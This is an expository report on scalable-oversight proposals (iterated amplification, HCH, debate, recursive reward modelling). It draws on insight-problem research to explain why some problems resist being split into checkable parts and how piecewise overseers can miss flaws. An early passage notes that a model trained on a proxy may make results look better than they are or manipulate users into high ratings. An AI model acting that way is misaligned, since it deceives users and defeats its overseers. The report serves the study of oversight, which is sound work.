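# Problems that resist decomposition and what they imply for factored oversight

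## What factored oversight asks of a problem

Factored oversight is a family of proposals from AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their users intend. The proposals are for supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for a person to judge as a whole. The overseer splits the work into small parts, people or trusted models judge each part, and a rule combines their judgements into a verdict. All of the proposals depend on decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers together answer the original. It is not yet known how many questions can be split this way. Psychologists were collecting difficult cases long before AI oversight was a concern. These cases are puzzles that people work on for a long time without progress, then solve once they see the puzzle differently.

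### Why supervise by parts

A developer who trains a model needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how this can be done. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image. Neither can readily score a transit system, an economic policy or the defence of a large computer network, because no single person can take in enough of the material to judge it. The developer could wait to see how the transit system turns out, but each data point would take ten years to arrive. The developer could also use a stand-in such as reported user satisfaction, but a model trained hard on it may learn to make results look better than they are, or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

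The hope is that someone who cannot judge the whole transit plan can still judge parts of it, such as whether the construction estimate matches comparable projects, whether a certain group of passengers loses its route, and how often the trains will break down. Enough of these judgements might be combined into a judgement of the plan.

### Four schemes

In iterated amplification, a person answers a question with help from several copies of the model in training. The person poses a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and a copy answers each before the person answers the original question. The model trains to predict the answers this team gives, and copies of the improved model help with the next questions. At the start the copies answer at random, so the model learns only what the person can do alone. The person can then use its help to answer slightly harder questions. Christiano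 and colleagues require only that the helpers improve the person's answer somewhat. They tried the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the model learned them almost as quickly as when it was trained on the correct answers. A hand-written program split the tasks, though, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks.

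HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version of this process. In it, a person answers questions with access to a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a nonprofit that ran experiments on the idea, gives a more concrete picture. Someone with fifteen minutes and a computer can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has fifteen minutes. If every copy has 100 assistants too, the third level down holds a million workers. None of them has thought about anything for more than fifteen minutes, and most don't know the original question.

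In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with a choice of holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about other considerations, such as the beaches or the February weather, or other destinations, such as Hawaii. A debate follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments, and that path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both sides chose their best moves. The scheme therefore depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this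 claim as an empirical matter, although they also prove results about idealised judges.

Recursive reward modelling builds on a common training method, in which one model learns from human feedback to score outputs and another trains to earn high scores. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) add assistants for the human who gives the feedback. Suppose the AI writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the user scores the novel using their reports. Those agents learned their narrower jobs from human feedback in the same way.

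Factored oversight works only if a problem meets three conditions. Somebody must be able to name useful subquestions before knowing the answer. Each subquestion must be easier to judge than the original problem. And correct answers to the subquestions must together settle the original.

The schemes place these burdens differently. In iterated amplification and HCH, the person has to find the subquestions, at least at first. In debate, the AIs choose which points to pursue, so the judge doesn't have to come up with them, but the debate has to end at a statement the judge can assess. Leike and colleagues set two other requirements. An assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate, and the list of things to evaluate must be exhaustive, because training can push any neglected aspect of the work in an arbitrary direction.

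Christiano and colleagues think the conditions will often hold. They point out that human organisations regularly outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of a model would not have. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because people in organisations spend years on a problem and carry much of what they know in their heads, which a fifteen-minute worker cannot do.

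### Producing an answer and checking one

Factored generation uses decomposition to produce an answer, while factored evaluation uses it to check an existing one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the difference with a grammar exercise. Participants list all the nouns in a sentence in the generation version, and choose the better of two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat", in the evaluation version.

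Ought began with generation and switched to evaluation in March 2019 for four reasons. Where experts or trained models already give good answers, it saw no point in rebuilding their ability out of small steps. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. The experiments had shown that generation needs enormous trees of work for any task of interest. Finally, evaluation is useful for training because it ranks answers directly, whereas a demonstration shows a model what to do without measuring how bad a given departure from it is.

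Checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, but Leike and colleagues point out that yes-or-no questions can be an exception, because a bare "no" gives the judge no reasoning to check. If the user also asks for an explanation, checking is usually easier again.

### Two puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi, which the French mathematician Édouard Lucas introduced in 1883, suits every one of these schemes. It has three pegs, A, B and C, and $n$ disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player has to bring the stack to peg C, moving one disk at a time and never putting a disk on top of a smaller one. The solution is a recursion:

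1. Move the top $n-1$ disks from A to B by this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the $n-1$ disks from B to C by this same procedure.

The largest disk never gets in the way of the others, so steps 1 and 3 are complete Tower of Hanoi puzzles, each one disk shorter. With no disks there is nothing to do. If $T(n)$ is the number of moves, then $T(0) = 0$ and

$$T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1.$$

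Adding 1 to both sides gives $T(n) + 1 = 2\,(T(n-1) + 1)$. Therefore $T(n)+1$ starts at 1 and doubles with every disk, so $T(n) = 2^n - 1$. Three disks take 7 moves. No method uses fewer moves. The largest disk has to move at least once, and it cannot move until all the others are stacked on a spare peg, so any solution must move the smaller stack twice.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 64 disks would take about 585 billion years at one move per second, but each worker in an HCH tree would have an easy job. A worker told to "move 40 disks from A to B" gives two orders to move 39 disks and moves one disk. Checking the final position decomposes just as well, using a halving method that Irving and colleagues describe for simulations. Suppose two debaters agree on the rules and the starting position but disagree about where the disks end up. They state the position at the halfway point, work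 out which half contains the disagreement, and halve again. After at most 64 rounds, they are arguing about a single move.

The philosopher Max Black posed the other puzzle in 1946. Take a chessboard and remove two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two adjacent squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board?

The obvious approach is to start placing dominoes. Every attempt fails, but a failed attempt rules out only that arrangement, and there are a great many arrangements. The solution takes three lines:

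- Each domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each.
- Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.
- The dominoes therefore cannot cover it.

These steps are easy, but it is hard to think of colour at all, since the question concerns only shapes. Psychologists describe this difficulty in terms of the solver's representation of the problem, which consists of its objects, the permitted moves and the goal. The solver first sees the board as an area to fill by placing dominoes. In the representation that works, the board is two groups of squares, one for each colour, and each domino takes one square from each group. Replacing one representation with another is called reframing, and a problem that most people solve only after reframing it is called an insight problem. The Tower of Hanoi, by contrast,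 is an analytic problem, which people can solve by known steps while seeing their progress. Psychologists disagree about whether the two types of problem require different kinds of thinking, and some of their experiments use the chessboard problem.

McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, conjectured that theorem-proving programs would also find the puzzle very hard. It is easy to state in first-order logic, a standard formal language for proofs, but the counting argument is not easy to translate into that language. Later proof assistants, which use richer languages, handle the colouring argument directly.

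The chessboard problem does technically decompose. A worker can pick an uncovered square, list the dominoes that could cover it (at most four), and ask for each one whether dominoes can cover the rest of the board. The answers combine correctly, and a large enough tree of workers would arrive at "no". But every branch fails for the same reason, which no worker ever sees. The tree also grows exponentially with the size of the board, while the colour argument stays three lines long. It is therefore more useful to define "resists decomposition" practically, to mean that nobody can find a split of manageable size without already having most of the solution.

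### Three kinds of resistance

Any of the three conditions can fail on its own. The rest of this report discusses the failures separately because they hurt different schemes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Sometimes nobody knows a useful subquestion until they have found the solution. Any fifteen-minute worker could answer "How many squares of each colour are left?", but a person who thinks to ask it has nearly solved the puzzle. This problem affects factored generation most. Factored evaluation may avoid it, since an AI that has found the colouring can present it, leaving the overseer three short lines to check. But evaluation can also require finding the right questions. An overseer who must list every way a research paper could be bad will miss any kind of fault that nobody has thought of. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look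 for omissions, which helps to the extent that the second agent can think of what the first one missed.

In other cases, every part passes inspection and the flaw lies in how the parts combine, as the chessboard can also show. If the missing corners are black and the board is cut down the middle, each half has 16 white squares and 15 black. Dominoes can cover either half exactly if one of them sticks out over the cut from a white square, so a checker who sees only one half will find nothing wrong. But a domino that covers a white square to the left of the cut covers a black square to the right of it. The halves don't fit together because the domino sticking out of one can't be the same as the domino sticking out of the other.

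Gaps of this sort are harder to spot in prose. Ought (2020) had people judge arguments about film reviews one step at a time. The conclusion of one argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was reaching the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited the film was spreading. Nothing connected the two, and the reviewer actually wanted the film's artistic take on history to spread. Judges missed the gap even though their task at that step was to decide whether the subclaims supported the conclusion.

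Finally, some part may be as hard to judge as the whole. Christiano and colleagues split the comparison of two transit designs into usefulness, cost, and a search for "any risks or possible problems", and that last item could retain much of the original difficulty. Ought found a small example in a review that recommends a film without saying so. One paragraph recounts the indignities that a woman called Ruth suffers until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality. Judging one sentence is easy but doesn't help answer the question, so a judge needs the whole paragraph, which leaves the task undivided. Ought expected larger trees to help by leaving room to discuss such nuances, and they would help if the discussion breaks into easier questions. But if each round of splitting leaves one subquestion as hard as its parent, a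 deeper tree only postpones the judgement that the overseer couldn't make.

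## The experimental case that insight problems are solved differently

People can follow their own progress on the Tower of Hanoi, but the answer to the chessboard puzzle, if it comes, seems to come all at once. Some psychologists explain this difference with the special-process view, which holds that insight depends on unconscious mental processes that step-by-step reasoning doesn't use. Others think insight is ordinary search that feels sudden. The disagreement matters most for factored generation, because if the special-process view is right, people may not be able to produce a reframing by answering a list of subquestions, no matter how many people share the list.

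### Warm and cold

In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) asked people to rate how close they felt to a solution as they worked, like the "warmer" and "colder" of the children's searching game. In their first experiment, 26 volunteers worked on ten problems. Five were multistep problems, including the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about measuring out 77 ounces of water with four containers. The other five were insight problems. One asked when water lilies that double in area every day will cover half a lake, if they cover all of it after 60 days. (The answer is day 59.) Every 15 seconds, when the experimenter gave a click, the volunteers marked a point on a 3 cm line that ran from "cold" to "hot".

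For each correct solution, Metcalfe and Wiebe measured how much warmth rose between the first rating and the last one before the answer. They then compared the two types of problem within each person, using a rank correlation called gamma. Take every pair made up of one insight problem and one non-insight problem that the person solved. If $C$ is the number of pairs in which the non-insight problem warmed up more, and $D$ the number in which it warmed up less, then

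$$G = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A value of 0 means problem type makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the non-insight problem always warmed up more.

Nineteen people gave usable data. The others had solved no problems of one type, or had solved problems too fast to leave any ratings. The average correlation was .26 when Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the rise per unit of time, and .23 when they measured the total rise. They call both results significant, but the evidence is weaker than that implies. If problem type made no difference, correlations at least this far from zero would occur about 6% and 12% of the time (t = 2.02 and 1.63).

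The second experiment is more convincing. It compared insight problems with exercises from a school algebra textbook, and 39 of its 73 students gave usable warmth ratings. The correlations were .35 and .32, and chance would produce results like these less than 2% of the time. A correlation of .35 means that warmth ratings rose more steadily for the algebra problem in about two pairs out of three. This is a real tendency, but it is far from cleanly dividing the two types of problem.

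Metcalfe had already found a more dramatic pattern in 1986, when people working on insight problems and anagrams rated their warmth every 10 seconds on a ten-point scale. According to Metcalfe and Wiebe, warmth rose by at most one point over the whole attempt in 78% of the cases where the person got the right answer. Before a wrong answer, warmth tended to climb gradually.

One weakness of these experiments is how the problems were classified. Metcalfe and Wiebe admit that they had no well-defined criterion for insight problems, and they mostly chose ones that other writers had labelled that way. They also felt free to drop problems that earlier participants had described as a grind, which would tend to sharpen the contrast.

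Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, got around this by using a single type of problem and asking people after each one whether they had had an "Aha!" experience. Their 36 participants saw three words, such as "power", "shoe" and "radish", and looked for a fourth that forms a compound with each ("horse"). Over the last three ratings before a solution, warmth rose by 2.59 points on a five-point scale when the solution came with an Aha, and by 1.43 points when it didn't. However, only about four solutions per participant came without an Aha and took long enough to measure. Researchers who used magic tricks instead of word puzzles did not find the pattern.

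Warmth ratings are also a poor guide to whether a particular solution came through insight. Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, found almost no case-by-case correlation (.08) between flat warmth ratings and reported insight. This may be partly because a person can feel steady progress along a mistaken path and then suddenly see the right one.

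### Guessing which problems one will solve

In the second experiment, Metcalfe and Wiebe had students rank each set of five problems, before starting on it, by how likely they thought they were to solve each one in four minutes. Among the 48 students who solved some but not all of the problems of each type, the correlation between this ranking and what they went on to solve was .40 for algebra and .08 for insight problems, which is indistinguishable from zero.

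The students were also overconfident, apparently more so about the insight problems. They expected to solve 59% of those but solved 34%, while for algebra they expected 73% and solved 55%.

Metcalfe and Wiebe tested whether some insight problems were consistently harder than others across participants. They ranked the problems by how many participants had solved each one, and that ranking predicted individual success very well, with a correlation of .77 for insight problems and .60 for algebra. So the insight problems did differ reliably in difficulty, but the people about to attempt them couldn't tell which were harder.

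### Steering by signs of progress

Herbert Simon and his colleagues had modelled problem solving as a search guided by the kind of signal that warmth measures. The solver compares the present state with the goal, makes a move that reduces the difference, and repeats. This saves an enormous amount of work because the solver can ignore every path that leads away from the goal. The model fits algebra and logic exercises well, but on an insight problem the signal stays nearly flat until the solver finds the answer.

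Anyone who manages a large divided task depends on similar signals. Suppose an overseer has forty workers on forty lines of attack and can continue only ten of them. The overseer would naturally keep the lines whose workers report progress. If the problem needs a reframing, the line that is about to succeed may look no better than those that will fail. It may even look worse if Metcalfe's finding about wrong answers holds more widely, because some of the encouraging reports will come from workers who are gradually convincing themselves of a wrong answer.

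Iterated amplification has a related difficulty. Christiano and colleagues require only that the helpers improve the person's answer somewhat, which is a modest requirement when answers can improve gradually. But there is no obvious way to improve an answer to the chessboard puzzle somewhat unless someone thinks of colour.

These experiments measured how close people felt to a solution, not how close they were. An outside observer may do better, as the .77 correlation shows, if many people have already tried the same problem and the observer knows how they did. Overseers could collect such records for routine work, but no such record exists for a research question that is still open.

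### Representational change

Why would people get stuck on a problem that they are able to solve? The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson thought that any account of insight had to answer this, and also had to explain how people get unstuck when nobody has told them anything new. His answer is representational change theory, which Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, set out and test. It describes a sequence:

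1. The solver reads the problem in the light of past experience and forms a first representation of it. This brings certain knowledge to mind and leaves other knowledge dormant, which limits the solutions that the solver will consider.
2. The solver searches among those solutions. If none of them works, the solver reaches an impasse, a state of having no moves left that seem worth trying.
3. Persistent failure leads to a change in the representation. Ohlsson and his colleagues don't claim that this is deliberate. They describe it as one of the mind's responses to being stuck.
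4. The new representation brings different knowledge to mind and opens up different moves. If the solution is now only a few steps away, the solver gets there quickly.

This would explain the warmth ratings. In step 2, searching harder doesn't bring the solver closer to the answer, because the answer isn't among the possibilities the solver is considering.

Step 3 can happen in several ways. In constraint relaxation, the solver drops a requirement that the problem never imposed. In an example from Knoblich and colleagues, people facing a locked door normally look for the key because they assume they must not damage the door, but in an emergency they may do better to look for an axe. In re-encoding, the solver perceives the same material differently, as when figure and background change places in an ambiguous picture. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) also describes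 elaboration, in which the solver adds information to the representation, perhaps after looking more closely at the problem. Noticing the colours of the chessboard's squares is probably an example of elaboration.

In chunk decomposition, the solver breaks a familiar perceptual unit into its parts. The Roman numeral VII is easy to break into a V and two I's because each of those means something on its own. The numeral X is harder to break up because it consists of two slanted lines that mean nothing separately. Knoblich and colleagues call VII a loose chunk and X a tight one.

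Chunk decomposition gives a person a finer description of a task without dividing it into subquestions. Someone who suddenly sees X as two crossed sticks still faces a task as large as before and has found nothing to delegate. Despite its name, then, chunk decomposition is not decomposition in the sense that matters for factored oversight.

A later version of the theory allows the sequence to repeat. *The Roles of Internal Representation and Processing in Problem Solving Involving Insight* (Wareham, 2017) explains that the solver searches, gets stuck, changes the representation, searches again and may get stuck again. A new representation only has to make further search possible, so it can be just as wrong as the old one. Wareham also analysed the theory mathematically and found that, without further restrictions, the time needed to solve problems in this way grows faster than any polynomial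 in the size of the problem. People solve such problems in minutes, so something not included in the theory must narrow down the representations they try.

### Matchstick arithmetic

To test the theory, Knoblich and colleagues needed problems that look alike but call for different changes of representation. They used false equations written in Roman numerals with matchsticks. The solver must make each equation true by moving exactly one stick, without discarding any.

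People bring three habits from school arithmetic to these puzzles: they don't change a number at will, they don't turn a plus into a minus, and they expect an equation to state a calculation, so "3 = 3 = 3" looks pointless. Knoblich and colleagues predicted that a habit would be harder to give up the more of the equation it governs, so the first would be the easiest to drop and the third the hardest. They also predicted that solutions that break up a tight chunk would be harder than those that break up only loose ones.

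In the first experiment, 20 students in Hamburg had up to five minutes for each problem. They then did a second set with new problems of the same types. Unsolved problems counted as taking 300 seconds.

| Type | False equation | Solution | What has to change | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | the value of a number | 40 s | 33 s |
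| B | I = II + II | I = III − II | a number and an operator | 155 s | 38 s |
| C | III = III + III | III = III = III | an operator and the form of the equation | 300 s | 10 s |
| D | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | a number, by taking the X apart | 140 s | 42 s |

The order of difficulty for types A, B and C was as predicted, and D was harder than A. The theory made no prediction about how D would compare with B or C. The same order appeared in an experiment in Munich with different equations, and again with students in Chicago who were less used to Roman numerals.

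The second set gave the more striking result. At least half the students failed the first Type C problem, yet the median time on the next one was ten seconds. The experimenters told students the solution whenever time ran out. The result therefore shows that a single exposure to the new representation, whether the student found it or heard it, removed nearly all the difficulty.

The students may have merely learned what a solution looks like. Knoblich and colleagues tested this with 78 students in Chicago by varying whether the second set of problems repeated the numerals of the first, their order, both or neither. Overall success rose from 66% to 96%, and the similarity of the problems made little difference. Students solved Type C problems faster when they were more similar, but even the least similar took a median of only 19 seconds.

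A last experiment separated the two sources of difficulty. Knoblich and colleagues gave some students the Type C puzzle in reverse, starting from an equation like VI = III = III, which becomes true when the second equals sign turns into a plus. The students could see the odd form from the start, so they didn't have to think of it. All of them solved this version the first time they saw it, compared with 61% for the ordinary version. The same manipulation made little difference to Type D (69% and 61%), where students have to see that an X is made of sticks, and seeing an equation with two equals signs doesn't help with that.

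There is a strong case that the difficulty comes from how people represent the problems. All the problems take one move to solve, so the harder ones don't have longer solutions. The case that people solve them by a distinct process is weaker. Knoblich and colleagues object that trial and error can't explain why some moves occur to people later than others without added assumptions about the order in which people try them. But an opponent can add those assumptions, and perhaps people do search in the ordinary way, trying familiar moves first and strange ones last.

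A factored scheme would solve the equation XI = III + III if one worker listed its 13 sticks and others tried each stick in each possible position. A first worker who still sees numerals, however, might list "the X, the I, the three I's", and the others would then work from a list that doesn't contain the solution. An instruction to list physical sticks would prevent that, but whoever writes the instruction has already made the change of representation that the puzzle requires.

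### Thinking aloud

If the crucial steps of an insight happen outside awareness, making people describe their thinking might draw attention away from those steps and towards whatever is easy to put into words. Schooler and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments at the University of Pittsburgh. In one of their puzzles, an antique coin dealer is offered a bronze coin stamped "544 B.C." and knows at once that it is a fake. The solver has to remember that "B.C." means "before Christ", so nobody could have used it at the time.

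In the first experiment, the researchers interrupted students two minutes into each puzzle. For the next minute and a half, some students wrote down how they had been trying to solve it, and the others did a crossword. The writing group solved 35.6% of the puzzles, and the crossword group solved 45.8%. The crossword might have helped by giving people a rest, so the second experiment, with 123 students, added a group who worked without interruption. That group solved 51.2%, the crossword group 47.5% and the writing group 37.3%. Because the crossword group did no better than the uninterrupted group, the writing must have made students worse at solving the puzzles.

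The third and fourth experiments used a gentler procedure. Students said whatever crossed their minds as they worked, and the experimenter prompted them if they fell silent for 15 seconds. They attempted both insight problems and analytic problems of similar difficulty. In the third experiment, thinking aloud reduced success on the insight problems but not on the analytic ones. In the fourth, the gap between silent and talking students was 35 percentage points on insight problems and less than 2 on analytic problems.

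This contrast counts against the explanations that talking used up mental effort or made people nervous, because either should have hurt performance on the analytic problems too. Talking didn't just slow people down either, since those who solved an insight problem while talking took no longer than those who worked silently. Maybe people are embarrassed to abandon an approach they have announced. To test this, Schooler and colleagues told some students in the fourth experiment that they might be stuck in a mistaken way of seeing the problem and should try another. Talking still lowered these students' scores on insight problems by 22 points. Surprisingly, it now also lowered their scores on analytic problems, by 29 points. The researchers suggest that the hint led students to treat ordinary problems as if they had a trick in them. The hint didn't help anyone solve the insight problems, which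 is discouraging for any plan that relies on telling workers to look for a reframing.

The large effects in the last two experiments come from three insight problems, though, which Schooler and colleagues picked because they had shown the strongest effect in the earlier experiments. The gap of about ten points in the first two experiments is a safer estimate.

Later attempts to reproduce the finding have mostly failed. In *Verbalization and problem solving*, Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty had 40 people work silently and 40 think aloud on insight and non-insight problems, both verbal and spatial. Thinking aloud harmed performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but not significantly more on insight problems than on non-insight ones. Talking may therefore interfere with handling mental images, and so harm performance on the insight problems that involve them. Schooler and colleagues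 had considered this explanation and replied that talking did just as much harm on their non-visual puzzles. Several other researchers have found that thinking aloud makes no difference to success on insight problems. A recent example is Nkenguruke (2026), *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving*, but with 28 participants it could easily have missed an effect of ten points.

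The question matters in practice for factored oversight because these schemes depend on people putting their thinking into words. In HCH, a worker knows only what other workers have written down, and in debate, the judge can consider only what they can read or hear. If describing one's thinking interferes with insight, a scheme that requires a running account of every step will lose some of the reframings its workers would otherwise have found, and nobody will notice the loss.

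One remedy is to let people think in silence and write up the result afterwards. This should lose little, because the solution to an insight problem is usually easy to state once somebody has it. But in the first two experiments, the writing group was already slightly behind before the interruption, when nobody had written anything. The students knew they would have to explain themselves, and Schooler and colleagues suspect that this affected how they worked, though the early gap wasn't statistically significant. If the effect is real, it is a problem for oversight, because a worker who expects an audit is in the same position. AI workers may differ from people here, since a language model that writes out its reasoning can use the written steps to get further than it would without them.

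### Brain imaging

In *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight* (2004), Mark Jung-Beeman, John Kounios and their colleagues compared brain activity for the two kinds of solution. They gave people three-word puzzles like the one about "power", "shoe" and "radish", and asked after each solution whether it had come with an Aha. Brain scans showed more activity in part of the right temporal lobe, just above the ear, when a solution came with an Aha than when it didn't. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed a burst of high-frequency activity over the same region, starting about 0.3 seconds before people pressed a button to say they had the answer. In *The Prepared Mind* (2006), Kounios and colleagues reported that brain activity before a puzzle appeared was related to whether the person would solve it with an Aha.

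Laukkonen and Tangen cite this work among their evidence that reports of insight correspond to something objective, and that much seems right. The comparison is also fair, because the puzzles are all of the same type and only the reported experience differs.

It's less clear that the scans show how people found the answer. Pressing a button takes a few tenths of a second, so a burst 0.3 seconds beforehand may only mark the moment the answer reached awareness. What counts as an Aha also depends partly on how the experimenter describes it. Jung-Beeman's participants reported one for 56% of their correct solutions, while those of Kizilirmak and colleagues reported one for 76% on the same kind of puzzle. People also solve most of these puzzles within about 15 seconds, which leaves little time to reach an impasse, let alone recover from one by changing how they represent the problem.

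## The case that insight is ordinary search

Many psychologists hold the business-as-usual view, that people solve insight problems with the same memory, reasoning and trial and error they use on algebra. The answer seems to come from nowhere, they think, only because people can't observe most of their own thinking. This view grew out of Simon's model of guided search, which takes the set of states to search as given. That is reasonable for what *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) calls move problems, where the wording fixes the starting state and the permitted moves. An insight problem, however, allows several representations, each with its own set of states.

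### Searching for a representation

Craig Kaplan and Simon tried to fill this gap in *In search of insight* (1990). They proposed that a person who can't find the solution under one representation starts searching for another representation, and that this search works much like the first. Neither search can be exhaustive, so people rely on rules of thumb to decide what to try.

The chessboard puzzle suited the study because people begin by placing dominoes, which is hopeless. One participant, a graduate student in chemical engineering, worked on the puzzle for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

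Kaplan and Simon then varied the board. Some people got a blank grid, some got the usual coloured squares, some got squares labelled alternately "black" and "pink", and some got squares labelled alternately "bread" and "butter". The same proof works for all four. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank grid, and needed fewer of the hints the experimenter gave to anyone who was stuck. The other two groups fell in between. People may take the colours for decoration because they are so ordinary on a chessboard, while the words "bread" and "butter" are hard to ignore.

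The participants' comments as they worked suggested how people get from covering the board to counting colours. The quicker solvers noticed what stayed the same from one failed attempt to the next. Anyone who places 30 dominoes has two squares left over, always of the same colour. Even on the blank grid, a solver can notice that these two squares are never next to each other. Kaplan and Simon called this rule of thumb noticing invariants. *What makes an insight problem?* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2004) mentions this work as an exception to the general failure of search models to explain insight.

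The search account also fits the flat warmth ratings. Someone who tries one representation after another gets little closer to the answer by ruling one out, because so many remain. MacLellan (2011) argues similarly in *An Elaboration Account of Insight* that bad rules of thumb make insight problems hard, and that search is quick once the solver has reformulated the problem and has good rules of thumb. Both sides should therefore expect flat ratings followed by a sudden answer, so the warmth experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts.

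Macchi, Turco and colleagues (2026) object in *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* that a solver whose attempt fails learns that it failed, but not what to try instead. This seems to me the most serious objection.

Kaplan and Simon have part of an answer, since several failures together can reveal a pattern that a single failure doesn't. This works best when failures leave something to inspect, like the squares left uncovered on the chessboard. Someone solving the puzzle about the coin stamped "544 B.C." has no series of attempts to compare. Even on the chessboard, many things stay the same from one attempt to the next, including the shape of the dominoes and the position of the missing corners, and the solver still has to pick out colour. Wareham's analysis ran into the same difficulty, because something has to narrow down the representations people try.

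### Outside the square

In the nine-dot puzzle, the solver has to connect a three-by-three square of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. One solution starts at the bottom left dot and runs up the left column to a point one space above the top row. The second line runs diagonally down through the middle dots of the top row and right column, ending one space to the right of the bottom row. The third runs back along the bottom row to the starting dot, and the fourth runs diagonally through the centre to the top right dot.

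In 1981, Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba tested the traditional explanation for the puzzle's difficulty, which is that people see a square and assume their lines must stay inside it. If that were the whole difficulty, telling people that they had to go outside the square should nearly solve the puzzle. People who were told this did draw lines outside it, but only about a fifth found the solution. Most of the others needed the experimenters to show them part of it.

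Visual hints help no more than verbal ones. In *When insight just won't come*, Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001) used shading to show people the shape of the solution, and performance barely improved. Telling people that the shading was relevant produced a modest gain that could have been chance. Combining the shading with a spoken hint to leave the square helped only slightly. In the last experiment, people practised drawing the right shape on closely related puzzles, and still almost nobody solved the original.

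In 2001, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle proposed the progress-monitoring account, in which people choose lines that cross out as many dots as possible and check each line against the rate they need to finish. With $d$ dots and $k$ lines left, the next line should cross out at least $d/k$ new dots. When people can't meet this standard, they look for a different kind of move. The table compares a typical failed attempt, which follows the edges of the square, with the solution above.

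| Line | New dots needed | Failed attempt | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6/3 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/2 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2/1 = 2 | 1 | 2 |

The two attempts score the same until the last line, so a solver who plans one line at a time has no reason to leave the square until it is too late. Someone who can plan several lines ahead discovers the problem sooner. MacGregor and his colleagues could explain the difficulty of a range of nine-dot variants this way. On their account, solvers get stuck because they use a reasonable measure of progress that is useless for this puzzle, and no special process is involved.

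The same measure would mislead an overseer. An overseer who checked the failed attempt line by line would approve the first three lines, and each approval would be correct by that measure.

Representation still matters. People who never draw outside the square can't solve the nine-dot puzzle, however well they plan. Drawing outside it gives them many more lines to choose from, which creates a new search problem. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* describes a similar result with 168 people and a puzzle in which the solver rearranges sticks to turn five squares into four. A hint that narrowed the search and a hint that prompted a new representation each had little effect alone, but together they raised the solution rate.

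### Exceptions on both sides of the line

If insight were a separate process, researchers should be able to distinguish insight problems from other problems, or at least insight solutions from other solutions. This has proved difficult. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016) point out in *Intuition and Insight* that there are no agreed criteria for identifying insight problems. Most proposals appeal to the Aha experience, which makes the definition circular.

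Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, used solvers' own reports to identify insight solutions instead of classifying the problems in advance. They showed 51 students 32 short videos of magic tricks, each up to three times, and asked how each trick worked. The students rated their warmth along the way and then reported whether the solution had come with an Aha. Warmth rose by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale before insight solutions and by 0.3 points before the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

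This is weak evidence that the two kinds of solution develop in the same way. The comparison needed at least three ratings per trick, which left only 50 insight solutions and 162 others. Warmth ratings also hardly rose before either kind, so the experiment didn't reproduce the gradual warming that Metcalfe had found on ordinary problems. But solutions with an Aha were correct more often than the rest, 57% of the time against 37%, and the students were more confident in them. When an Aha solution was wrong, they were more likely to stick to it on a later multiple-choice question.

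The Aha experience doesn't follow the textbook categories closely either. In three experiments, psychologists in Melbourne had about 400 students rate the strength of their Aha from 0 to 100 after each problem. Classic insight problems were rated only about 10 points higher than standard non-insight exercises in the first experiment, and about 6 points higher in the other two. In the later experiments, a stronger Aha was also associated with correct answers on the non-insight exercises, though less strongly than on insight problems, so an exercise that one person solves by a known method can evidently surprise another.

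Impasses are less common than representational change theory suggests. In *Insight problem solving is not that special*, Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin (2023) gave 115 students insight and non-insight problems, allowed four minutes for each, and asked them to press a button whenever they got stuck. About 60% of the students reported no impasse on the insight problems they worked on in silence. Of the insight problems that students solved with an Aha, only 8% involved an impasse.

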